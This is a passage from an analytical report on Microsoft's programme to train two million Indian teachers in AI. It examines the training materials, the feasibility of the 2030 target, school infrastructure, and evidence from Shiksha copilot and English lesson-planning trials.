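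Microsoft said in January that credentials of this kind could help teachers qualify for a pay rise or promotion. That may be true in some American school districts, which pay more for extra training. In Indian government schools, the state decides what counts towards promotion, so a Microsoft credential would help only if the state recognised it.

Language may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Microsoft offers self-paced courses, live sessions and simulations in more than 13 languages worldwide, but the January announcement did not list the languages. At the end of the ISTE+ASCD module, Microsoft refers teachers who want more training in their own language to its partner companies. Bodhan AI's pilot already covers 12 languages for India alone. Microsoft could presumably translate its courses quickly with AI, but someone would still have to check the terms and replace examples from American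 schools.

Teachers may also want regular training rather than a single certificate. In a survey for Microsoft, 66% of educators wanted their institution to provide AI training monthly or quarterly, and 53% had received no formal training. The survey covered six countries, not including India, but one course is unlikely to be enough for Indian teachers when the tools change every few months.

### The framework behind the credential

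Microsoft promised Indian credentials that fit "national frameworks and the AI Literacy Framework", but it did not specify which national frameworks it meant. The AI Literacy Framework is a separate, international framework. The OECD leads it with the European Commission and Code.org, an American nonprofit that promotes computer science in schools. The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries that runs the PISA school tests, and India is not a member.

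The framework's authors published a first draft in 2025 for primary and secondary schools. It describes what pupils should learn, in four areas:

- **Engaging with AI** means noticing when a system uses AI and judging what it produces. A pupil might ask why a video site recommended a particular clip.
- **Creating with AI** means using it to make or improve something while thinking about ownership and credit.
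- **Managing AI** means deciding which parts of a task to hand over. A pupil might let a chatbot suggest questions for an interview but write up the answers herself.
- **Designing AI** means learning how a system works by shaping one, for example by choosing the pictures that train an image classifier.

In Microsoft's *Understand the AI Literacy Framework, in partnership with ISTE+ASCD*, teachers practise matching a situation at school to one of these areas. They must work out who is responsible for what before they choose a tool, and then plan one safeguard. Suppose a teacher wants Copilot to draft report card comments. That falls mostly under managing AI, and a sensible safeguard would be to leave out pupils' names and read every comment before it goes home.

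The framework overlaps with the AI lessons in CBSE's curriculum for Classes 6 to 8. CBSE's exercise with named and unnamed notebooks and its work on biased data both fall under designing AI in the framework. Microsoft's introductory module on AI concepts would give a computer teacher some background for these lessons, but the two courses are mainly about using AI well, so CBSE's own handbooks would help her more.

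The two courses are a poor match for Classes 3 to 5. Microsoft said the Indian programme would embed computational thinking in everyday teaching, but neither has a module on it. Either the company plans to add one for India, or it expects CBSE and NCERT to cover the topic.

### A Microsoft trainer's slides

The clearest evidence of how Microsoft trains Indian teachers is *Transforming Learning and Teaching with AI*, a set of slides by Vinnie Jauhari of Microsoft Elevate for an NCERT training series. The slides begin with the Indian economy and then move to demonstrations of Copilot. They are an example of the company's training, not the programme's syllabus. They are undated but probably older than the Indian programme, because they describe teaching tools as "coming to" the Copilot app, and Microsoft said those tools had arrived by January 2026.

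The demonstrations start with preparing lessons. Teachers learn to request a lesson plan, a quiz or a rubric (a table of what earns which marks). They also learn to make a presentation by giving Copilot the subject, level, length and any points it must include. They can then ask for changes, add teaching notes, replace pictures and translate the text into a local language. Most of this would be familiar to anyone who had used a chatbot for a week, but it would be a helpful start for a teacher who had never used one.

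The next topic is "agents", which here means chatbots that a teacher sets up for pupils by describing in ordinary language what they should do. Suggested uses include exam practice, extra help in a subject, support for pupils with disabilities and career counselling. The slides list these together, although their risks differ greatly. A pupil loses a few minutes if a practice bot marks a sum wrongly, but could act for years on bad advice about which subjects to drop. The slides also describe agents as "mentors" and a "personal tutor", the kind of language that Microsoft's own AI literacy course teaches educators to avoid.

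Microsoft made its ready-built study agent for students aged 13 and older, so most pupils in Classes 3 to 8 are too young for it. The slides do not cover what happens when a pupil relies on a chatbot too much or confides in it. Microsoft has since addressed this in Behind the Chat, a set of classroom resources on privacy, critical thinking and healthy boundaries with AI that it is introducing in the Philippines, according to Gadgets Magazine.

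Jauhari then presents several "coaches" that give pupils and teachers automatic feedback. Reading Coach assigns passages for a child to practise. It can detect English and Hindi automatically, and supports at least 12 major Indian languages for passages that a teacher reviews herself. Speaker Coach gives feedback on speed, pauses and variation in pitch when someone rehearses a presentation. Similar tools cover mathematics and web search. Reading Coach seems the most relevant to India because many children in Class 3 struggle to read, but each child needs time with a device and a quiet enough room.

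The slides on class analytics explain how to count posts, replies and reactions in Microsoft Teams, and how to see assignments, attendance and grades in one place. They advise teachers to review the figures weekly and combine them with their own impressions. This could help a school that runs its classes on Teams spot a pupil who has stopped handing in work. A school where pupils have no accounts would have nothing to analyse. Even where the data exists, a reaction to a post is weak evidence that a child has learned something.

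In one exercise, Copilot turns a handwritten paragraph about a paper company into a table. According to the paragraph, the company has 2,000 employees, but the four offices listed have 100, 400, 300 and 700, a total of 1,500. The other 500 may work in the company's paper mills, or the paragraph may be wrong. Copilot could copy every figure correctly and still produce a misleading table, because a tidy layout makes people less likely to add up the columns. The exercise would have been ideal for teaching teachers to check the figures, but the slides don't mention the gap.

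Near the end, the slides list Microsoft's six principles for responsible AI: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Some of these are duties of whoever builds the system. A teacher can't make Copilot more transparent, though she can protect her pupils' data and take responsibility for what she hands out. The next slide is more useful because it covers what teachers can do. Its instructions are to review AI-generated content for accuracy, fairness and appropriateness before pupils see it, and to encourage pupils to think about AI's limits, but it doesn't show teachers how to do either.

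Roughly two-thirds of the 40 or so slides present or demonstrate Microsoft products, and a few more list Microsoft's courses. The slides cover GitHub Copilot, which is for programmers, and licensing and return on investment, none of which a schoolteacher needs. Two slides cover responsible AI, and only one of them is about checking output. Slide counts are a crude measure of the time spent on each topic, and Jauhari may have discussed mistakes at length during the demonstrations. But the difference is large, and teachers who download the slides later get only what is written on them.

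The slides link to further courses, including Microsoft's *AI for educators*, which has a module on basic concepts, one on Copilot and one on helping pupils to use generative AI. Teachers who follow the links would get a better balance than those who see only the slides.

### An illustration: one lesson on magnets

This invented example shows what checking a lesson plan involves. A Class 6 science teacher wants a 40-minute lesson on magnets for 45 pupils. She has six magnets and no projector. Microsoft Research describes a lesson plan as having three parts: what pupils should learn, how to teach it and how to find out whether they have learned it. She asks Copilot for all three and tells it the class, topic and length of the lesson, but forgets to mention the equipment.

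Copilot suggests that pupils use a magnet to sort everyday objects. The lesson ends with a short video and a five-question quiz. The plan looks good, and she could print it straight away.

The teacher checks the lesson plan against the textbook. In the plan, pupils are meant to conclude that "magnets attract metals", but according to the textbook, magnets attract iron, nickel and cobalt, and not metals such as copper or aluminium. She corrects the sentence, then finds the same mistake in the quiz answers, where question 3 gives a mark for predicting that aluminium foil will stick. If she had corrected only the first page, pupils who understood the lesson would have lost a mark.

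Copilot has also put a steel spoon in the list of magnetic objects, a problem the textbook doesn't help with. Magnets barely attract many stainless steel spoons, even though steel is mostly iron, so she tests three from home. One sticks and two don't. She keeps all three because pupils will have to explain why objects that look the same behave differently.

The remaining changes depend on her class. She deletes a paragraph on electromagnets, which pupils study in a later year. She replaces the video with a demonstration and puts pupils in groups of seven or eight, with one magnet per group. Finally, she asks for a version in Hindi and compares it with the Hindi textbook, since a fluent translation may still use different scientific terms.

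In the ISTE+ASCD module's terms, she has revised the conclusion, rejected the electromagnets and verified the spoons. She could do this because she knew some physics, had a textbook and owned a magnet. A good current model would usually get Class 6 magnets right, which makes her task harder in one way, because after twenty correct plans she may stop checking the textbook.

### What teachers did in the first Delhi schools

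Accounts of the first schools in Delhi suggest that teachers used Copilot much as the slides recommend. SuperKalam's *Microsoft to train 20 lakh teachers in AI by 2030, launches initiative*, a news digest for people preparing for India's civil service exams, says teachers were learning to use Copilot to plan lessons and hold pupils' attention. They made posters, infographics and presentations. They also used AI tools to assess pupils, find gaps in their learning and write revised tests.

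The digest is thin evidence because it condenses press coverage and doesn't quote a teacher or give the number who took part. LAEX's *Microsoft Elevate for Educators in India*, another exam digest, places the first schools in Rohini and Dwarka, two large suburbs, while Microsoft held its event in central Delhi. Both could be right if several CM SHRI schools started together. But LAEX also puts the target at 21 lakh (2.1 million) institutions, which is more than ten times Microsoft's figure and more than all the schools in India, so its other details may be unreliable.

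Teachers need to take more care when they use AI to test pupils for gaps in their learning than when they use it to make posters. If a poster has an odd picture on it, someone will probably notice and the teacher will replace it. To find gaps, the teacher may have to give the tool pupils' answers or marks, so it matters whether she uses a school account or a personal one. She also has to decide whether the tool's result is right. A child who misread the question can give the same wrong answer as a child who doesn't understand fractions, and a teacher who has watched him work is better able to tell which happened.

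The accounts also seem to conflict with Microsoft's promise of hands-on training "before AI tools are introduced into classrooms". On launch day, teachers in Delhi were apparently already using Copilot for their lessons while still learning how. The promise may refer only to tools that pupils use themselves, in which case there is no conflict. If it also covers tools that teachers use, training and use overlapped from the start.

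For lesson planning, that overlap probably helps, because teachers learn more from preparing next week's lesson than from watching a demonstration. For assessment, Microsoft would do better to keep to the order it promised, because a teacher who hasn't yet learned to question the tool's results could give a child weeks of extra work on something the child already understands.

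## Can the programme reach two million teachers by 2030?

Microsoft can probably reach two million teachers by the end of 2030 if it counts everyone who attends a webinar or finishes a short online course. Giving them all the live training it has begun in the Philippines would require far more trainers than it has announced. Poor school equipment is unlikely to stop many teachers from taking an online course, since they only need a phone, but many schools lack the equipment pupils would need to use AI in class.

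### Progress since the launch

By early December 2026, more than nine months after the launch, Microsoft had not published a count of the teachers it had trained or certified in India. News and web searches, including some about the CM SHRI schools in Delhi, found no count from anyone else.

The lack of a teacher count so far is only weak evidence that the programme is behind. Microsoft reported its Indian training totals in January and December 2025, so a first count may follow soon.

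The 75 CM SHRI schools where the programme starts can't add much to the total. Delhi's government has 1,075 schools and 16,633 teachers, according to The Pioneer's *School teachers to get AI training for classrooms*. That is about 15 teachers per school. If the CM SHRI schools are of average size, they employ roughly 1,160 teachers, which is about how many people Microsoft needs to train every day to reach its target.

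Delhi also trains the same teachers itself, so the effect of Microsoft's training will be even harder to isolate. In October 2025 the state's training council planned a two-day AI course for 100 computer science teachers from 50 schools, who would then guide their colleagues. In June 2026 it opened an online course called Digitally Empowered Teachers to staff in government, municipal and private schools, including the CM SHRI schools, according to SCERT Delhi's *A Massive Open Online Course (MOOC) for all teachers* (2026).

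### The arithmetic of the target

"By 2030" more likely means by the end of that year than by its start. *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Panda, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Amanda Craig gave "the end of 2030" as the deadline for the wider goal of 20 million people, which includes the teacher target.

| Period | Months | Teachers a month |
|---|---|---|
| From the launch to the end of 2029 | 46 | 43,000 |
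| From the launch to the end of 2030 | 58 | 34,000 |
| From December 2026 to the end of 2030, if Microsoft has trained nobody yet | 49 | 41,000 |

A rate of 34,000 teachers a month is slow by Microsoft's own standards. The company says it trained 5.6 million people in India in 2025, or about 467,000 a month. At that rate, it would train two million teachers in just over four months. Free Press Journal reported that Google plans to train over 400,000 teachers in Maharashtra in 18 months, which works out at about 22,000 a month in a single state.

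A pace of 34,000 teachers a month is very fast for small-group training. In the government's own pilot, each master trainer taught about 20 teachers in a month, according to Amar Ujala's figures. At that rate, Microsoft would need about 1,700 trainers, all working every month until the end of 2030. But if it ran live online classes of 500 teachers, as Assam does, it would need only 68 classes a month.

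Two million is about a fifth of India's schoolteachers. India had 10.3 million in 2025–26, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Beyond the Numbers* (2026), which summarises UDISE+, the education ministry's annual collection of school data.

Microsoft's two main targets, two million teachers and 200,000 institutions, imply ten teachers per institution, but the average Indian school has seven. If Microsoft trained every teacher in 200,000 average schools, it would reach only 1.4 million. It would have to find the rest in bigger schools, in colleges and vocational institutes, or among teachers who sign up on their own.

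A company usually reaches only a few teachers per school. Macmillan Education, a publisher that offers Microsoft's courses to Indian schools, had shared them with over 10,000 schools before the launch and "built awareness around AI" with over 15,000 educators, according to a company statement in The Week (2025). That is about 1.5 educators per school. At that ratio, the programme would reach 300,000 teachers in 200,000 schools, or 15% of the target.

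The target of eight million students remains unexplained. India has 24 pupils per teacher, so two million teachers would have about 48 million pupils. Microsoft has previously counted far more students per teacher. In 2016–17 it said that an earlier programme, Project Shiksha, had trained 8,124 teachers and benefited 361,000 students, or about 44 per teacher (Microsoft, 2017). At that ratio, two million teachers would benefit almost 89 million students.

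The eight million may be the students at the 25,000 institutions that are due to gain "AI readiness". That would average 320 students per institution, a plausible size for a secondary school or vocational college. Microsoft has not confirmed this, but it would explain why the number is so oddly small.

### What happened in the Philippines

Microsoft has published more about its results in the Philippines, where the Department of Education (DepEd) runs the public schools. Those figures give some idea of how many teachers respond to this kind of offer and how the company counts them.

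The Philippine version of Elevate for Educators is small and fairly intensive. Microsoft and DepEd introduced it on 5 November 2026. Audentes Technologies provides live instruction and digital credentials for 2,000 teachers, starting with two virtual sessions that month, according to *Microsoft, DepEd to train 2,000 teachers on AI use, digital safety* (Quiambao, 2026). The training ends in May 2027, so Microsoft plans to credential an average of about 290 teachers a month. To meet the Indian target in the same way, it would have to credential them about 120 times as fast.

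Earlier in 2026, Microsoft and DepEd had run a much larger but lighter programme on using Copilot Chat. According to Microsoft (2026), more than 175,000 educators registered and nearly 75,000 attended the main event live. The company says the programme "already reached more than 175,000 educators", so it counts everyone who registered, including the about 100,000 who missed the live event. DepEd later offered recorded training to all registrants, so some of those who missed the event may have taken the training later.

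This is the best available evidence of what Microsoft might mean by "reach" in India, and it is an encouraging sign of demand. The Philippines has about a million public school teachers, so around 17.5% of them registered within months, close to the share Microsoft needs in India. If Indian teachers registered and attended at the same rates, one national campaign would bring in about 1.8 million registrations and 770,000 live attendees.

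But such a campaign would be harder to organise in India, because it has no single employer like DepEd that could invite every teacher at once.

In a third Philippine project, some teachers made little use of a tool after training. In 21 weeks, Microsoft and DepEd trained over 2,100 teachers to use Reading Progress, which analyses recordings of children reading aloud. This was good progress if, as is probable, this is the project for which Microsoft (2026) gave a 2026 goal of 3,000 teachers in 1,500 schools. But the pilot covered only 3,431 students, fewer than two per teacher, and they submitted 8,381 recordings, or about four per teacher. Some teachers may have trained late in the period, and others may have chosen only their weakest readers. Even so, many of the 2,100 probably had not yet made the tool part of their normal teaching.

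### Webinar, course or classroom?

The likelihood of success depends almost entirely on what a teacher has to do to count.

| What counts as "trained" | What two million would take | Likely by the end of 2030? |
|---|---|---|
| Attending a webinar | 27 events as large as the main Philippine one | Yes |
| Finishing a short online course | About 4.3 million enrolments, if 46% finish | Yes, if states tell teachers to take it |
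| Earning a credential in live classes | 1,000 programmes as large as the Philippine one | No, at anything like the current pace |
| Using AI well in an observed lesson | Classroom visits, which Microsoft has not promised | Nobody would know |

The 46% comes from a 2019 study of free online courses from Harvard and MIT by the education researchers Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente. Only about 3% of everyone who enrolled in 2017–18 finished, compared with 46% of those who had paid for a certificate. Indian teachers would not pay for Microsoft's courses, but an order from their employer might motivate them about as much. Without such an order, completion could fall towards 3%, and Microsoft would need more than 60 million enrolments, about six times the number of schoolteachers in India. An hour-long credential should have a much higher completion rate than university courses that last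 for weeks, but a course that short is not much more than a webinar with a certificate.

Certificates also vary in what they require. Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a private university, "trained and certified" more than 3,600 schoolteachers through six online sessions, according to The Pioneer's *Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham trains 3,600 teachers in AI* (2026). A head teacher can't tell from the word "certified" whether those teachers had to pass a test or just attend.

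Microsoft could measure classroom use by visiting 1,000 trained teachers chosen at random and recording whether each one uses AI to prepare lessons and whether she checks the results. A sample of that size would estimate each share for the whole group to within about three percentage points. Two observers, each making three visits a day, would need most of a school year. This would cost little compared with the rest of the programme, and the result would be more informative than the running total, which counts how many teachers have taken a course but doesn't show whether they go on to teach differently.

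### Earlier mass training in India

Microsoft has trained large numbers of Indian teachers before. Bill Gates, then its chairman, launched Project Shiksha in December 2003 to teach computer skills to government school teachers. The target was 80,000 teachers in five years, according to Digital Learning's *Landmark Success for Microsoft Project Shiksha* (2008), and Microsoft reported training 200,000 after four. The magazine wrote that the company had surpassed the target "by 250 per cent", but 200,000 is 250% of the target, or 150% above it.

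Project Shiksha relied on agreements with governments. Microsoft signed memoranda with ten states, set up 11 training academies, and worked with two school networks that the national government runs. By January 2008 it had trained teachers in all 514 Navodaya schools, which are boarding schools for talented rural children, and expected to finish the 923 Kendriya Vidyalayas by June, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft Project Shiksha trains 200,000 teachers* (2008). Schools in networks like these are the easiest to cover, because one employer can send all the teachers on a course.

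Microsoft's count had reached 770,000 teachers in 12 states by its 2015–16 report, according to SiliconIndia's *Over 7 Lakh School Teachers Equipped With IT Skills In India*. That is an average of about 5,100 a month over more than 12 years. The new programme has to train teachers almost seven times as fast. At the old pace, reaching two million would take more than 32 years. The following year, Project Shiksha added only the 8,124 teachers mentioned above, which suggests that Microsoft had largely moved on from the project.

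Project Shiksha was slower because it began when few teachers had a computer or a good internet connection, and many had to travel to an academy. Microsoft can now put a course online and enrol the next 100,000 teachers at very little cost. This makes the higher target believable, but the two totals may represent quite different amounts of training.

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. By June 2008, Microsoft had spent $20 million on Project Shiksha and trained over 240,000 teachers, according to IT World Canada (2008), or about $83 per teacher. At that rate, training two million teachers would cost about $167 million, or $34 million a year, without allowing for inflation. Smith and Crampton put Microsoft's spending on AI skills programmes in the Global South at more than $2 billion in the last fiscal year, although this includes donated technology and discounts. The annual cost of training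 the teachers would be less than 2% of that.

Microsoft has also run AI courses with CBSE, on a far smaller scale. In September 2019 the board announced three-day training for 1,000 teachers of Classes 8 to 10 in ten cities, according to Microsoft's *Collaboration to empower educators to impart AI-powered learning in CBSE schools* (2019). The teachers, nominated by CBSE, were to practise with Microsoft products such as Teams, OneNote and Minecraft, build simple chatbots and learn the basic ideas of AI. At 100 teachers per course, Microsoft would need to hold about 340 courses a month to reach two million by the end of 2030. Three days of training would give most teachers a much better start than an hour online, but it would take them out of school for a total of six million working days.

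The chipmaker Intel ran a comparable programme, Intel Teach, in India and dozens of other countries from 2000. In its main course, which originally took about 40 hours, each teacher planned a whole unit of lessons. By Intel's own count, the programme trained more than ten million teachers worldwide. A company can therefore reach millions of teachers with a fairly demanding course, but Intel took over a decade to do it and depended on education ministries to supply the teachers.

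The Indian government has shown that it can train teachers faster than either company. Between August 2019 and October 2020, it reported training about 1.75 million teachers and school heads face to face through NISHTHA. Nearly all of them were trained before schools closed in March 2020. The states could therefore train about 250,000 people a month, because they told teachers to attend.

NISHTHA's later online totals are harder to compare with Microsoft's target. The first online version had 18 modules, so a teacher who took all of them could appear as 18 enrolments and 18 completions. Microsoft's count would have the same problem if it added up certificates from several short courses.

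### Which limits matter for training, and which for teaching?

Most of the shortages in Indian schools affect what teachers can do with AI in class more than whether they can take a course.

| Limit | Effect on online training | Effect on using AI in class |
|---|---|---|
| No electricity at school | Small, if the teacher has power at home | Rules out most uses |
| No working computer | Small, if she has a phone | She can prepare lessons on her phone, but pupils can't try the tools |
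| No internet at school | Small, where there is a mobile signal | Rules out most live use |
| Only one teacher | She has to study outside school hours | She has little time to prepare for several classes |
| Vacancies and other duties | Can delay or prevent it | Leave less time to plan and check |
| Course or tool not in her language | Can prevent it | Makes mistakes more likely and harder to fix |

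Electricity has nearly stopped being a problem. In 2025–26, 95% of schools had it, although the remaining 5% still amount to about 73,000 schools.

In official figures reported by Careers360, the share of schools with computers rose from 64.7% in 2024–25 to 69.9% a year later, and 67.4% had internet. But only 57.9% of schools had a functional computer in 2024–25, according to Free Press Journal's *Over 23% Of Maharashtra Schools Lack Functional Computers, UDISE+ Data Reveals*. So about one in ten of the schools with computers had none that worked.

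Government schools are much worse equipped than average. Only 25.5% of them reported a working desktop computer in 2025–26, compared with 63.2% of private schools that receive no state aid (Anand, 2026, *Years after NEP spoke of digital literacy, 3 of 4 govt schools*). Only 11.7% of government schools had a working laptop. The share of government schools with a working desktop rose by 5.3 percentage points in three years. At that rate, about a third will have one by 2030.

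Private schools can't explain the whole gap between 25.5% and 69.9%. The official figure for "computers" probably includes tablets and other devices. In Uttar Pradesh, for example, 60.1% of all schools had computers in 2024–25, up from 26.8% two years earlier, according to the Ministry of Education's *Unified District Information System for Education (UDISE+) 2025-26* (2026). But only 6.4% of the state's government schools had a working desktop in 2025–26. A tablet is enough for a teacher who wants a lesson plan, but it is much less useful for teaching computing to 40 pupils. A single desktop in the head teacher's office wouldn't help with that either.

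In Delhi, 99.9% of government schools have a working desktop. The share is 95.2% in Punjab and 85.8% in Tamil Nadu, but only 7.6% in Madhya Pradesh. This is another way the CM SHRI schools differ from those in the large northern states.

Internet connections have spread much faster than computer laboratories, at least in some states. The two right-hand columns below come from the Ministry of Education's *Functional Computer Labs and Internet in Government Schools* (2026). They cover only government schools with Class 6 or above, where CBSE's curriculum introduces AI, in 2024–25. The first column, from Anand, covers all government schools, including small primaries, in 2025–26.

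| State | Working desktop | Computer laboratory | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh | 17.6% | 30% | 99% |
| Assam | 13.1% | 58% | 97% |
| Bihar | 9.5% | 19% | 86% |

A Class 6 teacher in Bihar can probably watch a Microsoft webinar at school, but four in five such schools have no laboratory where pupils could train an image classifier. In West Bengal, only 18.6% of schools had internet in 2024–25, according to the Ministry of Education's *Various Technological Infrastructure and Facilities in Schools* (2026). Teachers in the rest would depend on mobile data, which they might have to pay for themselves.

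Even a teacher who prepares everything at home may struggle to show it to the class. Nearly seven in ten Indian schools have no smart classroom (a room with a digital display), according to a 2026 study by NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute, reported by NDTV. Copilot's slides are of little use in those schools, but teachers can still use it to write a quiz to print or to improve their plan for a blackboard lesson.

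Microsoft could still meet its targets. According to Anand's figures, about 216,000 private schools and 256,000 government schools have a working desktop, so Microsoft could reach its 200,000 institutions using only schools with computers, or even only private schools with computers. Relying on these schools is the easiest way to meet the numerical targets, because they have the connections, the devices and often the English-speaking staff. But it would widen the gap that Smith and Crampton said they wanted to close. A count of teachers by state and school type would show whether this was happening, but Microsoft has not promised one.

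### Staff and time

About 101,000 Indian schools have only one teacher. They make up 7% of schools but employ 1% of teachers, so Microsoft could leave them out and barely affect its total. Their teachers might gain more than most from help with planning, because they teach several classes at once. But if one of them leaves for a three-day course, the school has to close or find a replacement. An online course in the evening may be the only realistic option for these teachers.

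Unfilled posts cause similar trouble in larger schools. A parliamentary committee put the number of vacant teaching posts at about a million in 2025. Bihar and Jharkhand have severe shortages, according to The Logical Indian's summary of the NITI Aayog study, *Over 1.19 Lakh Schools Lack Electricity, Around 98,592 Have No Girls’ Toilets*. The national average of 24 pupils per teacher hides these shortages, since one school can have too many teachers while another nearby has too few. Where posts are empty, other teachers cover the extra classes, so a head teacher has good reason to refuse them time off for training.

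Teachers also do a lot of non-teaching work. The Right to Education Act of 2009 bars the government from using them for non-educational purposes, but makes exceptions for the census, disaster relief and elections. Those exceptions matter a good deal in the programme's first years, because India plans to count its population in February 2027 with around three million field workers, many of them teachers. State elections and revisions to the voter lists take up more of their time, and school records, including the UDISE+ returns, add paperwork.

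These duties delay training more than they prevent it, because a teacher who misses a course in February can take it in July. But they make a steady pace of 34,000 teachers a month unlikely, so Microsoft will probably train most teachers in bursts, during holidays and whenever a state sets a deadline.

### Languages

Language can stop a teacher during the course, if she can't understand it, or afterwards, if the tool doesn't work well in the language she teaches in.

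The first problem is easier to solve, since Microsoft can afford to translate its courses. Until it does, they will mostly suit teachers who are comfortable in English or another language already on offer. This could skew the programme towards city and private schools, but wouldn't stop it from reaching two million teachers, since that is only a fifth of India's total.

The quality of the tools is harder to judge. In 2024 researchers from AI4Bharat, the group at IIT Madras, published MILU, a test of exam-style questions in 11 Indian languages, and tried it on 42 AI models. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, got nearly three-quarters of the answers right. The models did worse in languages with less written material online, and worse on law, the arts and other subjects that depend on local culture than on science. AI has improved a lot since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what Copilot can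 do now. But models probably still do better in Hindi than in smaller languages such as Odia, and better in science than in local history.

Multiple-choice tests also miss some of what teachers need. An AI-generated worksheet can be correct but use formal words that nine-year-olds don't know. An experienced teacher will usually notice this, but she then has to rewrite the worksheet. After doing this a few times, she may go back to writing her own, though she would still count towards the two million.

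## Does this kind of training and software help teachers?

AI tools save teachers time on lesson planning. In two randomised trials in England, teachers saved 25 and 49 minutes a week, and reviewers found no drop in the quality of their materials. Training courses increase teachers' knowledge of AI, but there is little evidence that they change how teachers work. There is no published study of Elevate for Educators itself.

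The closest Indian evidence is a study of Shiksha copilot, a lesson-planning assistant that Microsoft Research India built with the Sikshana (also spelled Shikshana) Foundation for government schools in Karnataka.

### How Shiksha copilot makes a lesson plan

In the first pilot, a teacher told the tool her curriculum, language, class and subject, and it put a plan together straight away. For a larger test, the developers had people check the plans before teachers saw them. Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues (2025), in *Shiksha Copilot*, describe the process:

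1. The developers scan the state's textbooks, turn the pages into text and cut it into short passages sorted by chapter.
2. An AI model (OpenAI's GPT-4o in the study) drafts a list of what pupils should learn from a chapter. A curator, who is a teacher or student teacher with a degree in the subject, corrects the list.
3. The model looks up the relevant textbook passages and writes a plan from them. It follows the five stages that Karnataka's education department requires: engage, explore, explain, elaborate and evaluate.
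4. The curator checks each part of the plan and rewrites whatever is wrong or impractical.
5. A smaller model translates some of the plans into Kannada, the state's main language, and another curator corrects the translation.
6. A teacher finds the plan, usually on her phone, saves a copy with her name on it and changes what doesn't suit her class.

Looking up passages before writing, as in step 3, is called retrieval-augmented generation. It keeps the lesson plan close to the pupils' textbook. Without it, a model writes from what it learned in training and might follow another state's syllabus.

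Curators changed only 4% of the 7,744 blocks of text they reviewed in the English plans, and most of those changes were to formatting. But they had already done the harder work in step 2, because the model's lists of learning objectives were often superficial. The list for a chapter on the reflection of light left out the types of mirror and how images form. The 4% also depends on how strict the curators were. Only one person checked each plan, and some curators changed nothing while others changed up to one block in six.

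The Kannada plans were much worse. Curators edited 94% of the blocks in 26 translated plans, nearly always to fix the language. In one correction, they replaced a word for glasses with the word for mirrors. The translation model was small and AI has improved since, so a current tool would probably do better. Teachers wanted plans in Kannada, though. The 26 plans made up less than 3% of the library but more than a quarter of the copies teachers saved.

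Most teachers in the study never asked an AI model to write a plan. Only 146 of them could do that or use the chatbots. The rest chose from plans that had already been checked, and in the last month they could also generate question papers. The study therefore tests a good library of plans as much as it tests an AI assistant. Microsoft's courses teach teachers to use Copilot, and those teachers have to check all of its output themselves.

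### What changed for teachers in Karnataka

The study ran from December 2024 to March 2025, with 1,043 teachers from 757 government schools. These were probably the teachers in the first phase of the state's plan, which Deccan Herald reported would train 1,000 teachers from 750 schools. Each teacher attended a three-hour training session. Four mentors then each supported about 250 teachers through WhatsApp, phone calls and visits. Five of the paper's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and the other four at Cornell University.

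Much of the benefit was time saved on paperwork. Teachers in Karnataka have to submit written lesson plans to the authorities. Each plan used to take 45 to 90 minutes, but with Shiksha copilot most teachers finished in under 15. Some officials insist on handwritten plans, so teachers copied out the AI's text by hand. A teacher with 18 years' experience told the researchers that she and her colleagues submit the same plans every year "just for records". The state could save teachers even more time by asking for fewer plans.

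The researchers surveyed teachers before the training and again three months after they got the tool. The 406 who answered both surveys reported spending an average of 2.02 fewer hours a week on lesson planning. Their stress about the demands of teaching fell by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale.

The two-hour figure is probably too high, because many teachers hardly used the tool. About 61% of users made plans on only one day, averaging 2.6 plans in a ten-week term. Even if each plan saved 90 minutes, these users would have saved only about four hours over the term. But the less active teachers in the survey reported saving 1.5 hours a week, or 15 hours a term.

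Other things could explain the difference. The second survey came near the end of the school year, when there may be fewer new lessons to plan, and the study had no comparison group to show whether this mattered. Only 39% of the teachers answered both surveys, and those who liked the tool were probably more likely to reply.

Teachers also said they used more activities in class. The plans were designed for schools with little equipment, so the activities rarely cost anything. Microsoft's *India's schoolteachers are drafting better lesson plans faster, thanks to a copilot* describes an earlier test in which a teacher had his class use hibiscus juice to find out which liquids were acidic. But the evidence that teaching changed comes mainly from what teachers and mentors said, and the researchers did not measure pupils' learning. Some schools also had problems that no lesson plan could solve,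 including one that had three teachers for seven classes.

### Ninety seconds or fifteen minutes?

Microsoft's best-known figure for Shiksha copilot comes from one teacher in the first pilot, which covered just over ten schools. According to Microsoft Research, Parimala H V, who teaches science in Bengaluru, used to spend at least an hour on each lesson plan, but with the tool she had a full one within 90 seconds. That may well be how long the software took to write the plan, but it leaves little time to read it. In the later study, teachers took up to 15 minutes, even though curators had already checked the plans. NCERT's training slides nevertheless list plans "in under two minutes" as an outcome.

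Developers elsewhere have also reported large time savings. *ConnectED* (2026), a paper on a Vietnamese planning tool, reports that preparing a 45-minute lesson took 15 to 20 minutes instead of three to four hours. In England, Oak National Academy, a public body that publishes lesson materials, said that its AI assistant, Aila, saved teachers around three and a half hours a week. According to Booth's *Meet Aila, Oak Academy's new AI assistant*, that figure came from research with about 60 teachers. A randomised trial later found a saving of 49 minutes.

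The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that pays for trials in schools, funded that trial and an earlier one of ChatGPT. The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) evaluated both.

| | ChatGPT, 2024 | Aila, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 259 science teachers in 68 schools | 464 primary teachers in 108 schools |
| Comparison group | Used no generative AI | Could use any AI tool except Aila |
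| Lessons covered | Science in two year groups | All subjects |
| Weekly planning time with the tool | 56 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Weekly planning time without it | 82 minutes | 3 hours 19 minutes |
| Saving | 25 minutes (31%) | 49 minutes (24%) |

The only training in the ChatGPT trial was an online guide, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024). Teachers mostly used the chatbot to write quizzes or find ideas for activities. A panel of experts compared lesson materials from both groups without knowing which teachers had used ChatGPT, and found no evidence that the quality differed.

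NFER's *Lesson planning using AI lesson assistant, Aila* (October 2026) is the newer evaluation. The sample size in the table comes from the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter*. Independent teachers judged the Aila group's materials no worse than the others, but fewer than one in five users felt the tool had meaningfully changed their teaching or planning.

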